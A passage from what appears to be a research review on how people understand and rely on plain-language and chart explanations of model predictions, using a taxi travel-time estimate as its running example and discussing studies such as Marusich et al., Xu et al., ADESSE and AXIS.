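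Half of the 240 participants read the direct texts and half read the stories. All saw the same graphs and answered six questions that had right and wrong answers. The questions were about interest rates and about tutoring and exam results. For example, participants had to recognise when a third factor explained a link between two others.

The main analysis found no clear advantage for the stories. It estimated that the odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with a story, but the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, which includes both a large benefit and serious harm. A second analysis, of the average effect across the whole group, gave 1.89 with an interval from 1.02 to 3.48. Since the conclusion depends on the statistical model, the study doesn't establish that stories improve comprehension. The stories did make readers feel more present in the situation, and a rating of the text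 could easily reflect that feeling.

In a separate study, Deng and colleagues watched 24 people who could switch between a graph, direct text and a story. Participants generally began with the graph and the numbers, and turned to a text when they were unsure of a direction or didn't know how something worked. They then checked their conclusions against another format. This supports offering a chart and a text together, at least to people with time to compare them, though a passenger at the kerb may read only one.

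### Testing the taxi explanation

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used objective comprehension questions to test whether laypeople understand the same feature attributions better from a chart, a text or both. The closest study, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), compared all three formats with 85 healthcare practitioners. It mainly examined when people rely on wrong advice, so it belongs with the studies of trust and reliance.

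A taxi company could run the missing experiment. It would show some people the chart with four bars, others the passenger's text, others both, and a control group only the estimate and its range. Every explanation should contain the same contributions, comparison with an average trip, and landmark. If only the text mentioned that the estimate ignores road closures, its readers would do better on a question about a closed bridge just because they had been told the answer.

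The questions could use several invented trips:

| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "Is the estimate longer than your usual ride, or longer than an average trip?" | Whether the reader knows the comparison |
| "On this Sunday at 8 am, did the time and day raise or lower the estimate?" | Whether the reader uses the explanation when it contradicts common sense |
| "How many minutes would you save by leaving at 3 am?" | Whether the reader notices that the explanation doesn't answer this |
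| "Which two reasons added about the same amount?" | Whether the reader can compare contributions |

The experiment would need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose 60% of readers answer a question correctly with the chart and 70% with the text. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 350 people in each group if everyone answers one question. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because someone who misunderstands one trip is likely to misunderstand the next.

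## Studies of trust and reliance

Understanding an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people tell good predictions from bad ones. A passenger could answer every comprehension question correctly and still miss a train because the estimate was wrong. In many studies, researchers ask readers how much they trust a model and count a higher rating as a success. They less often record what people do when the prediction is wrong. In several studies that included this measure, a plain-language explanation made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often.

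### When more trust is a gain

Suppose a passenger's train leaves in 24 minutes and the app estimates that the taxi ride will take 21 minutes. The passenger can rely on the estimate or move the booking to a later train.

| | The ride takes 24 minutes or less | The ride takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger follows the estimate | Catches the train (appropriate reliance) | Misses the train (overreliance) |
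| Passenger rejects the estimate | Rebooks for nothing (underreliance) | Rebooks in time (appropriate reliance) |

Higher trust moves passengers from the bottom row to the top. This helps them when the estimate is correct and harms them when it is wrong, so they benefit overall only if trust rises mainly for correct estimates.

Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, uses the same definition of appropriate reliance and discusses its weaknesses. Under this definition, whether reliance is appropriate depends on the decision's outcome, although following a usually reliable prediction can be sensible even when that prediction turns out to be wrong. If a lorry overturns in front of the taxi, the passenger who relied on the estimate was unlucky rather than careless. Researchers therefore have to look at many decisions.

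They also have to consider how often the model is right. In a task with two options, let $p$ be the share of right predictions, $r$ the share of right predictions that people follow and $w$ the share of wrong ones that they follow. The share of correct decisions is then

$$A = p\,r + (1-p)(1-w)$$

If the model is right 80% of the time and people follow 80% of its right predictions and 40% of its wrong ones, they decide correctly in 76% of cases. If an explanation makes them follow both kinds 10 percentage points more often, they decide correctly in 82% of cases, although they have become no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. With a model that is right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy from 68% to 66%.

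To detect overreliance, a study needs to include wrong predictions and report those results separately. The fatty-liver study used only correct predictions, so it could not have done so. Trust ratings are more informative when participants have a reason to be accurate. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay users earned a bonus for correctly estimating the quality of an AI's predictions about skin lesions, which favored neither high nor low trust.

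### Narratives in three styles

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by a narrative explanation. Half of the 320 participants judged whether pupils would pass a class, and the other half whether people earned more than a certain income. Each participant made 20 decisions and saw a table of facts and a GPT-4o prediction for each. A quarter of each group saw no explanation, and the rest saw one in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

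GPT-4o made these predictions itself from the facts in the table. Its explanations were therefore not translations of an attribution vector, and the reasons it gave may not have been the ones that produced its answer. The experiment shows how people react to a fluent explanation, but not how they would react to a faithful explanation of another model.

The explanations did not detectably affect accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03). In an unplanned analysis, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions, and much of the increase came from the wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

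The accuracy result doesn't rule out a small benefit or a small harm. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so if people had followed its predictions 5 percentage points more often, whether they were right or wrong, their accuracy would have risen by only about 2 points. With 80 people per style and 20 decisions each, the study could easily have missed a difference of that size.

The neutral texts increased reliance the most. The effect was weaker with the extremely persuasive texts, perhaps because participants found the exaggeration unconvincing. A taxi company therefore can't assume that plain, modest wording prevents overreliance. The extremely persuasive texts also slowed participants down, even though timing began only after the full text appeared.

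*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even wrong ones.

### Explanations without information

If fluent text is enough to increase reliance, then text that contains no information may increase it too. A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the case. In the taxi app, one example would be "We calculated this estimate from the details of your trip", which is true of every trip.

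Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested written explanations with online workers who solved chess puzzles. When participants made a wrong move in the practice section, an assistant recommended the best one. One group got no explanation, another got a placebic one, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third got an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved more puzzles without help.

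In this test, the informative group averaged 0.129 on a score for speed and accuracy, compared with 0.110 for the group without explanations and 0.102 for the placebic group. Only the difference between the informative and placebic groups was statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction or in their ratings of how well the assistant explained its moves, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown the advantage of the informative texts.

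To the researchers' surprise, the placebic texts were no more satisfying than no explanation. They suspect that the messages annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. With about 30 people per group, the survey could also have missed moderate differences. The puzzles measured what people had learned about chess, not whether they knew when to reject advice.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews earlier studies that came closer to measuring reliance, but their results conflict. In one, placebic explanations, which contain no real information, strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. In another, they increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when people thought a machine had. A taxi company could settle the question for its own app by showing some passengers a placebic explanation and others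 the real one. If the real explanation raises trust no more than the placebic one does, its content is not the reason for the increase.

### Narrated SHAP values and distorted inputs

In the next study, language models rather than people read the narratives and made every decision, so its results are hypotheses about human readers. The study is still relevant to the taxi app because its narratives did translate SHAP values.

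In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) reused the household electricity forecasts from their earlier study, where such narratives had received high quality ratings. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives for 60 weekly forecasts and also served as judges, making 2,730 judgments across five tasks. In three of the tasks, the judges estimated the size of a forecast's error under different conditions. In the main comparisons, they saw the inputs and the SHAP values, with or without a narrative.

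| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a placebic comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast from normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
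| Recognise a forecast from distorted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The last two rows belong to one task. None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant.

For the placebic comparison, the researchers gave the judges a narrative about a different week. With these mismatched texts, the judges were right in 45.8% of cases, and their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 with matching narratives and 3.81 with no narrative. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. The evidence for this is weak, because all the differences are small and the increase with mismatched texts narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

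The narratives were also unlikely to help with this task, because SHAP values explain how a model arrived at a forecast, and the judges had to say how far off the forecast was. The error was "medium" in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always answered "medium" would have been right 48.3% of the time, slightly more often than the real judges were under any condition.

The results on distorted inputs are more worrying. The researchers changed the previous weeks' consumption data so that it was too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season, then reran the forecasting model and SHAP. The new narratives described the SHAP values faithfully, but those values explained a forecast that made no sense for the time of year. With a narrative, the judges detected only half as many of these unreliable forecasts as without one.

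The narratives made the judges more likely to accept every kind of forecast. The share of forecasts they called reliable rose from 95.0% to 98.3% for normal inputs and from 70.0% to 85.0% for distorted ones. Similarly, in Marusich and colleagues' experiment with people, reliance rose for both right and wrong predictions.

A taxi app could produce the same problem if a faulty location signal puts the drop-off on the wrong side of a river. The model would base its estimate on the wrong distance, and the text might correctly report that "the long distance adds 8 minutes". A checker that compares the text with the attribution vector would find no error, and the passenger might trust the estimate because the reason sounds sensible.

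People may react differently from these judges. Lukassen and colleagues think the problem could be worse with people, who tend to be more susceptible to fluent text. But the comparison may also understate how much a narrative can help people. A language model can easily read a list of SHAP values, so the narrative adds little for it, whereas many passengers would understand only the narrative.

### Clinicians, laypeople and police officers

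Most of the evidence on how people react to attribution charts comes from medicine. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular healthcare professionals liked SHAP charts, although several first needed an explanation of the axes and units. One said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* concludes that clinicians don't understand SHAP values well enough without additional verbal explanations.

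Many interviewees also felt the charts matched their clinical experience. One interviewee would have guessed that a certain blood value mattered most, and the chart showed that it did. This match is a good reason to think the model uses sensible inputs, but a weaker reason to trust its prediction for a particular patient, because a model can rank its inputs sensibly and still be wrong about that patient.

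Doctors have also responded well to SHAP values put into words. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* surveyed 12 cardiologists who read reports in which a language model described the SHAP values behind heartbeat classifications. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey did not compare the reports with a chart or with the prediction alone, or test whether the doctors would notice a wrong classification.

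*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared texts with charts, using a healthcare tool based on a regression model. Members of the public and medical students rated how well they felt they understood the explanations and how much they trusted them. Some explanations used SHAP, and others used a simpler method that removes one input at a time. Participants favoured the simpler method overall, but in most of the direct comparisons, the only clear difference was between the simpler method as a text and SHAP as a chart. The paper suggests that participants may have been responding to the text more than to the method.

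#### A text that helps and misleads

In the largest of these studies on decisions, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An AI model classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap of the areas that mattered to the model, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a text by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points.

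| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped people more when the AI was right also harmed them more when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly affect how readily people follow advice. The text had the largest effect in both cases, although the overall differences between the explanations were not statistically significant.

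These figures also show why accuracy can rise despite overreliance. Compared with the prediction alone, the text raised people's accuracy by another 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 6.5 when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a less accurate model, the text would still improve overall accuracy as long as the model was right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but overlooking a melanoma is much worse than seeing a doctor about a harmless mole, just as missing a flight is worse than reaching the airport early.

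When the AI was right, participants followed the text more than the heatmap or the similar photographs. The gap was more noticeable when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. Vague or generic reasons often seemed more convincing, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which covers the version of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

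Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, which had little room to fall because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help. The researchers attribute the small effect to expertise, and medical students did rely on the AI more. The text helped the physicians less than the prediction alone did, though this difference may be due to chance. It also brought their confidence more into line with their accuracy.

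In *Fool Me Once?*, a study of chest X-rays, Kayser and colleagues found that healthcare practitioners can be vulnerable too. Text explanations alone led to significant overreliance, and adding highlighted image regions reduced it. Both medical studies explained images, and a doctor can check a heatmap of an X-ray by eye. A bar chart of a taxi estimate gives passengers little they can check this way.

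#### The same facts as text and as a picture

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations for a task that resembles a driver's choice of where to wait. Participants chose an area on a map for a police patrol, saw an AI assistant's choice and then made a final decision. They were given no explanation, a text explanation, a visual one or both. The text used a template to state the confidence, the main contributions as percentages and a similar earlier case. The visual version contained the same information, so the comparison between the two formats is fairer than most.

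None of the explanations improved appropriate trust among 180 laypeople on any of the study's measures. The laypeople rated the visual and combined versions as more useful than no explanation, but did not trust the assistant significantly more. Twelve participants said they followed the AI if an explanation was hard to understand. A separate group of 12 retired Dutch police officers trusted the assistant more with the combined version, but did not make better decisions. With only three officers per version, this is very weak evidence.

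The task itself may have prevented any explanation from helping. The assistant was fictional, and the researchers decided in advance when it would be right. Based on the available location data, they classed it as trustworthy in four of the eight rounds, but they made it right in two of those rounds and two of the others. An explanation that accurately conveyed how good the data were would therefore not have helped anyone tell right choices from wrong ones. Laypeople chose correctly in about three of the eight rounds, fewer than the four they would have got right by always following the AI.

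### Why the results differ

| Study | Readers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* | 12 cardiologists | Ratings | 11 agreed that the reports increased their trust |
| *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* | The public and medical students | Ratings | More trust in a text than in a SHAP chart in most direct comparisons |
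| Xu and colleagues | 623 laypeople | Decisions | Largest gain with text when the AI was right, largest loss when it was wrong |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 physicians | Decisions | Little harm from wrong predictions, but least benefit from text |
| Marusich and colleagues | 320 online participants | Decisions | More reliance on right and wrong predictions, no detectable change in accuracy |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 180 laypeople | Decisions and ratings | No improvement in appropriate trust |

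Much of the difference between these results comes from what the studies measured. The first two studies in the table asked for ratings, as did the XAIstories survey, in which most laypeople found the stories convincing. Convincing text is also a likely cause of overreliance, so these ratings don't contradict the less favourable results. People can rate an explanation highly for trust and still be misled by it when the model is wrong.

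The task also matters, because readers can reject a wrong prediction only if they have some way to check it. In one of Zhang's experiments, 200 people guessed someone's profession from a short biography with the help of an AI. Explanations that highlighted the important words reduced overreliance on the AI when the biographies were easy, but they helped less as the biographies got harder and tended to increase overreliance on the hardest ones. A commuter may likewise notice that an estimate of 21 minutes is too short for a familiar route, while a visitor would have to rely on the app.

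Expertise probably helps for the same reason, but these studies don't isolate its effect. The physicians' accuracy was already too low to fall much, and very few police officers took part. Familiarity with an AI system is different from expertise and may even make people less careful. Zhang had 47 people make 50 decisions each, either in one session or in ten short ones spread over time. Overreliance increased in both groups as they made more decisions. A driver who reads the same kind of explanation 30 times a day might also stop questioning it.

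The texts also differed in content. GPT-4o explained its own predictions, GPT-4V gave reasons for another model's diagnoses, and only some of the studies used attributions. But even a faithful translation of an attribution vector would not solve the problem by itself, because the vector divides a wrong estimate among the features in the same way as a right one.

Readers can spot a wrong estimate from an attribution text only if they know something that contradicts the text. For example, a driver who reads "5.3 km" may know that the trip is twice as long. Details that readers can compare with the real trip are probably more useful for spotting errors than further reasons for the estimate.

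### Remedies for overreliance

Lukassen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a separate warning for unusual inputs, ideally shown before the narrative. The warning would come from comparing the input with the training data, so the language model could not explain the problem away. For the taxi app, it could read, "We have few past trips like this one, so this estimate may be far off."

A simple version would flag any trip with an input in the lowest or highest 1% of past values. With eight independent inputs, this would flag about 15% of ordinary trips ($1 - 0.98^8$), and passengers would soon ignore the warning. Flagging only the lowest and highest 0.1% would reduce the share to about 1.6%. The program should also check combinations of inputs. In the electricity test, low consumption was suspicious because it was winter, but the same figure could have been normal in summer. These checks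 would miss the closed bridge, since every input would look normal.

Marusich and colleagues cite a study of a related measure, in which Bo and colleagues found that permanent disclaimers tended to improve people's appropriate reliance on language models. But a permanent disclaimer is the same for every case, so passengers can't use it to work out which estimates to doubt.

There is more evidence for showing an error range. According to Zhang, several studies have found that showing a model's uncertainty helps people decide when to rely on it. An earlier experiment by Marusich and some of the same colleagues also found that people made better decisions with uncertainty information than with a prediction alone. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), people put more trust in the system with the higher stated certainty. This shows that they notice such numbers, but not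 that the numbers improve their decisions.

Stating a model's confidence does not always prevent overreliance, since models can be wrong with high confidence. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, even the version without an explanation showed the model's confidence, yet laypeople lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. The range also has to differ between trips. If the app added "give or take 6 minutes" to every estimate, passengers might become more cautious in general, but they would not learn which estimates are risky.

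If a passenger has 24 minutes to catch a train, the app could give a more direct answer than the range in the passenger's text, 16 to 28 minutes. If the company's records show that a quarter of similar rides took longer than 24 minutes, the app could write, "About 1 in 4 rides like this would miss your train." The passenger can act on that without knowing anything about distance or rush hours.

The evidence is mixed on asking people to judge for themselves before they see the prediction. Zhang cites studies in which this reduced overreliance, but users disliked it. In Xu and colleagues' study, half of the participants decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion. The others saw the suggestion immediately and reconsidered their decision after it disappeared. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups.

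Seeing the AI first seemed to make people more deferential. Among laypeople, the share who were wrong every time the AI was wrong was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, although this could be due to chance. Among physicians who read the texts, the share was 19 percentage points higher. Each layperson saw only two wrong predictions, so some may have been classed as deferential just because they found both photographs difficult.

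Few passengers would put up with guessing the travel time before every ride, and a visitor would have nothing to base a guess on. The pilots Zhang interviewed likewise rejected checking every recommendation, because it would burden them more than it helped. The app could ask for a guess only on rides where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as a trip to the airport by a driver who knows the route. If the driver enters 35 minutes and the model estimates 21, the app can show both numbers and ask whether a road is closed.

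## Studies with people acting as drivers and passengers

Most participants in the studies so far judged loans, medical images or forecasts. Two projects studied situations closer to taxi rides. In one, people played a game in which they chose where a taxi should go next, and in the other, they rated shared rides they imagined having taken. A third project used car insurance prices to find out what non-experts need besides a list of feature contributions. There is much less evidence from people who actually drive or ride, and most of it concerns pay or interruptions.

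### Advice on where to drive next

*ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) explains the advice of a program that tells a taxi driver where to go between fares. The program divides the city into a 20-by-20 grid. Every ten minutes, a neural network predicts the number of pick-up requests in each cell from 20 inputs, such as recent requests, the hour and the weather. A second network uses these predictions and the number of available taxis in each cell to recommend a move of up to two cells. This second network learned by trial and error in simulated shifts, gaining 10 points for each passenger it dropped off and losing 1 for each step without one.

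The first of the explanation's three parts lists the inputs with the largest SHAP contributions. Drivers can open this list for their current cell, the recommended cell and the next few cells on the recommended path. It explains the predicted number of requests, but not the recommendation. A driver might learn that recent requests raised the prediction for the station, but not why the program recommends the station over the airport. The 20 inputs also include the cell's two grid indices and the air pressure, which drivers would find as puzzling as passengers find latitude.

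The second part is a heatmap that combines demand and competition in one index. If $d$ is the predicted number of requests in a cell, $t$ the number of available taxis there and $\bar{d}$ the average number of requests per cell, then

$$\text{index} = 0.75\,\frac{d}{t} + 0.25\,\frac{d}{\bar{d}}$$

for any cell with at least one taxi. A cell without taxis gets an index of 0. The next table uses invented cells in a city with an average of 2 requests per cell. Its last column shows what would happen if the formula also counted the driver's own taxi.

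| Predicted requests | Available taxis | Index | Index with the driver's own taxi added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 3 = 5.25 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The third cell has six requests and no competition, so it should look the most attractive, but the map colors it the same dark red as the cell with no requests. The rule presumably exists to avoid dividing by zero, and counting the driver's own taxi would avoid that too. The second network never uses the index, so it may well recommend a cell that the map shows as worthless.

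The third part is an arrow in every cell, showing the move the program would recommend from there. The arrow is darker where the choice matters more, measured as the gap between the total rewards the program predicts for the best and worst moves. For example, the arrow is dark if those totals are 60 and 45 points, but pale if they are 52 and 50. Unlike a list of contributions, a pale arrow shows drivers that they would lose little by ignoring the advice, provided that the program's predictions are right.

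### How the players did

Twenty-eight people played two rounds of twelve moves, each round covering two simulated hours. They played one round with ADESSE's explanations and the other with maps from LIME, and half started with each kind. LIME treated the two networks as a single model and produced five maps per move, showing how the inputs in each cell influenced the advice. The players were not recruited as working drivers. They were 29 years old on average, and 22 of them had a university degree.

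| Measure | ADESSE | LIME maps | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to choose a move | 38.78 | 52.82 | 0.007 |
| Total reward | 98.18 | 90.18 | 0.080 |

After each round, the players rated seven statements, including that the explanations helped them understand how the program computed its advice and that the explanations showed them how reliable it was. ADESSE received significantly higher ratings on all seven.

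The result for reward in *ADESSE* is weaker than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, players "were significantly more satisfied, achieved a higher reward in the game" and chose faster. The p-value for reward is above the study's own significance threshold of 0.05, so "significantly" does not apply to it, although the sentence is easily read that way. The difference of 8 points is worth less than one extra passenger in two hours. The 95% interval, calculated from the reported test, runs from about −1 to +17 points, so the explanations may have brought in an extra fare or two, or nothing.

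The paper gives no unit for the time, but seconds seem likely. Part of the difference could be time spent waiting for explanations. In separate speed tests on a grid of this size, LIME took 10 seconds per explanation and ADESSE took 1.3, so the players' times would include that gap if they were timed while the program generated explanations.

LIME's maps were also a weak baseline because they contained about 2,800 values per move, compared with 840 for ADESSE. No group played without an explanation, so ADESSE may have helped the players or LIME's five maps may have confused them. The arrows also show the recommended moves for several steps ahead, which is extra advice rather than a reason for the current move. To measure the effect of the list of SHAP features, researchers would have to keep the heatmap and arrows the same and show the list to only some players.

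The study also does not show whether players followed good advice and rejected bad advice. The program averaged 6.85 points per step on test data, or about 82 points over twelve steps, less than the players scored in either condition. Players may have scored more because their rounds started at better places or times, but the best players may also have done well by ignoring some of the advice. Schleibaum and colleagues recorded how often each player followed the advice but do not report the result. Their appendix lists the game logs among its files, so someone could still check.

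### Choosing statements that please the passenger

ADESSE's designers wanted to improve both trust and decisions. *Explaining Ridesharing* (Zar, Hazon and Azaria, 2021) presents AXIS, a program whose only goal is to satisfy passengers who have just shared a taxi with strangers. AXIS compares the ride with a private taxi or public transport and picks the comparisons most likely to please the passenger, such as how much more a private taxi would have cost. Zar and colleagues point out that these statements do not explain the system's output, and they describe AXIS as persuasive technology meant to make people feel better about a choice they have already made.

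The program started with 17 possible statements. Sixteen came from combining four choices: private taxi or public transport, time or cost, an absolute or a relative difference, and the perspective of the shared ride or of the alternative. The last was about carbon dioxide. Zar and colleagues then ran four experiments with a total of 953 people on Mechanical Turk.

| People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
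| 343 | Choose from the 17 statements, in the role of the company's representative | Zar and colleagues kept six statements |
| 180 | Choose from the six statements | A neural network trained on the choices predicted 74.9% of new ones |
| 156 | Rate rides from 1 to 7, with AXIS's statements or the full facts | Higher satisfaction with AXIS (p < 0.00001) |
| 274 | Rate rides from 1 to 7, with AXIS's statements or randomly chosen ones | Higher satisfaction with AXIS (p < 0.001) |

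AXIS showed an average of 2.55 of the six statements. If people chose about as many, always predicting "not chosen" would be right in 57% of cases, which makes the 74.9% less impressive. The paper shows the average satisfaction ratings only in a chart, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The individual answers are available in a dataset by Zar, Hazon and Azaria, *Satisfaction from shared rides*.

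"The full facts" means the price and duration of both alternatives. Zar and colleagues chose this comparison because, in theory, a company that wants its ride to look cheap cannot gain by staying silent. Suppose one alternative, a private taxi, costs $5, $10, $15 or $20 with equal probability, and the company may keep quiet but not lie. If the company revealed only the $20 fare, a passenger who heard nothing would expect the average of the other three, $10. The company would then do better by revealing a $15 fare too. A passenger who heard nothing would now expect $7.50, so the company would also reveal a $10 fare. After that, a passenger who heard nothing would know that the taxi cost $5.

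Participants apparently did not reason this way, or they would have taken a missing price as bad news. But the two versions also differed in wording, which may account for some of the higher ratings. The full facts were plain amounts, while AXIS stated differences such as "saved you $6.3". The comparison with random statements is fairer, because those were also differences and there were about as many of them.

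One of the rides shows what AXIS leaves out. The shared ride took 13 minutes and cost $7.53.

| Alternative | Price | Duration | What AXIS told the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private taxi | $13.83 | 12 minutes | The shared ride saved $6.30; a private taxi would have cost 83% more |
| Public transport | $2.50 | 26 minutes | The shared ride saved 4 minutes |

The two statements about the private taxi give the same fact. People who chose statements for AXIS preferred percentages from the alternative's perspective, probably because they are larger. The $6.30 is 46% of the private fare but 84% of the shared one. The 4 minutes should be 13, according to the paper's figures. A checker like the ones used for narratives would have caught this.

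AXIS also left out the bus fare, which is what a passenger would most need to know before the next trip. The shared ride cost $5.03 more than the bus and saved 13 minutes, or about $23 for each hour saved. Some passengers would pay that and others wouldn't, but they can't decide from AXIS's statements. A passenger who learns the fare later may also be less satisfied than one who knew it from the start. The experiments could not detect this because participants rated imaginary rides once and never chose another.

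AXIS takes up a proposal by Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, that explanations should aim to raise people's satisfaction when a system has to balance their different wishes. In their example, Bob shares a taxi with Alice and is annoyed that it drops her off first. The app could tell him that her stop adds only five minutes to his ride, or that she teaches at 8 am and would otherwise be late. The second reason might calm him more, but it reveals Alice's schedule to a stranger. They assume that explanations will be true, and list privacy and the ethics of concealing information among the open questions.

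The same conflict would arise if a company used satisfaction ratings to pick reasons from an attribution vector. In Bob's case, Alice's stop might be the largest contribution and the one he least wants to read about. A rule that selects by size would name the stop first, while a program trained on ratings would learn to mention the rush hour instead. A company can avoid this by selecting reasons by size and using ratings only to choose between wordings of the same facts. It can also ask passengers about an unwelcome fact, such as whether the bus would have been cheaper, and reject any text that pleases them but leads more of them to answer wrongly.

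### Adding context to the contributions

Unlike the studies with ADESSE's players and AXIS's raters, Bove's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, tested whether people understood the explanations, using car insurance prices. The task resembles a travel-time estimate because a customer enters some details, a model returns a number, and SHAP shows how each detail affected it. Bove's interface shows each detail's contribution on its own card.

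Bove then tried two additions. The first gave users context through a text on how the system works and how to read the cards, a short note by an insurance expert on why each input can matter, and a card stating that gender does not affect the price. The second let users explore the explanation. They could sort the cards, for instance to see the details they could change first, and look up what the price would have been with a different car or driver's age.

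Eighty people without expertise in AI or insurance each used one of four versions in a laboratory. They advised a fictional customer, Marianne, who wanted to insure the car she shared with her 21-year-old daughter. With the interface in front of them, they judged whether Marianne's statements were right, for example that her car's make affected the price less than its model. They then rated their satisfaction.

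| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Context and exploration both made people more satisfied, but neither clearly helped them answer more questions correctly. People who had context, with or without exploration, averaged 15.49 correct answers, compared with 14.34 for the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Their satisfaction was also higher, at 4.68 compared with 3.96 (p = 0.0003). Exploration raised satisfaction from 4.11 to 4.53 (p = 0.03), but people who had it answered slightly fewer questions correctly, 14.68 compared with 15.13.

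Some of the gain from context may come from questions that the added text answers directly. One of Marianne's statements was that the price depended on both drivers being women, and only the versions with context had the card about gender. Since the whole gain is little more than one question, a few such questions could explain it. The card is still useful, because people can't learn from a list of contributions what the model ignores. The note about live traffic and road closures in the driver's text is useful for the same reason.

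Even with the best version, participants got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, although they could look everything up and guessing between true and false would have given 11 correct answers. Removing cards might have helped more than adding text, since participants had to work through details of two drivers, a car and a contract.

A small online pilot suggests that readers often miss the base value. It asked two questions about how the system works, including whether the price starts from an average of €15.50. The seven people who saw only the contributions answered 14% of these questions correctly, while the six who also had context answered 83% correctly. The exact figures may be unreliable because the pilot's overall scores don't match its scores by question type.

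Bove notes that exploration had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, where it improved understanding but not satisfaction. One of Bove's explanations is that people expect so little openness from insurers that they welcome any sign of it. Passengers may have different expectations of a taxi app, so a company shouldn't assume they will react the same way.

What-if examples did better in Bove's second study, in which 112 people advised a fictional customer whose loan application a model had rejected. Those who saw several sets of changes that would have reversed the decision understood more and were more satisfied than those who saw only one set. For the taxi, this would mean showing estimates for a few alternative departure times, such as 7 am, 10 am and 3 am, instead of just one.

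### Working drivers

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that gave working drivers feature attributions for a fare, a job offer or an arrival time and measured the effect. The largest related study, *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026), is about showing drivers how a fare is divided. In February 2024, Lyft began to show its drivers, for each ride, what the passenger had paid and how much of it went to the driver, to Lyft and to others, such as the government. Drivers had previously received this breakdown only in a weekly summary. Lyft introduced the change in major markets three months before the rest of the country, so the researchers could compare drivers with and without it, using data from 47 million rides.

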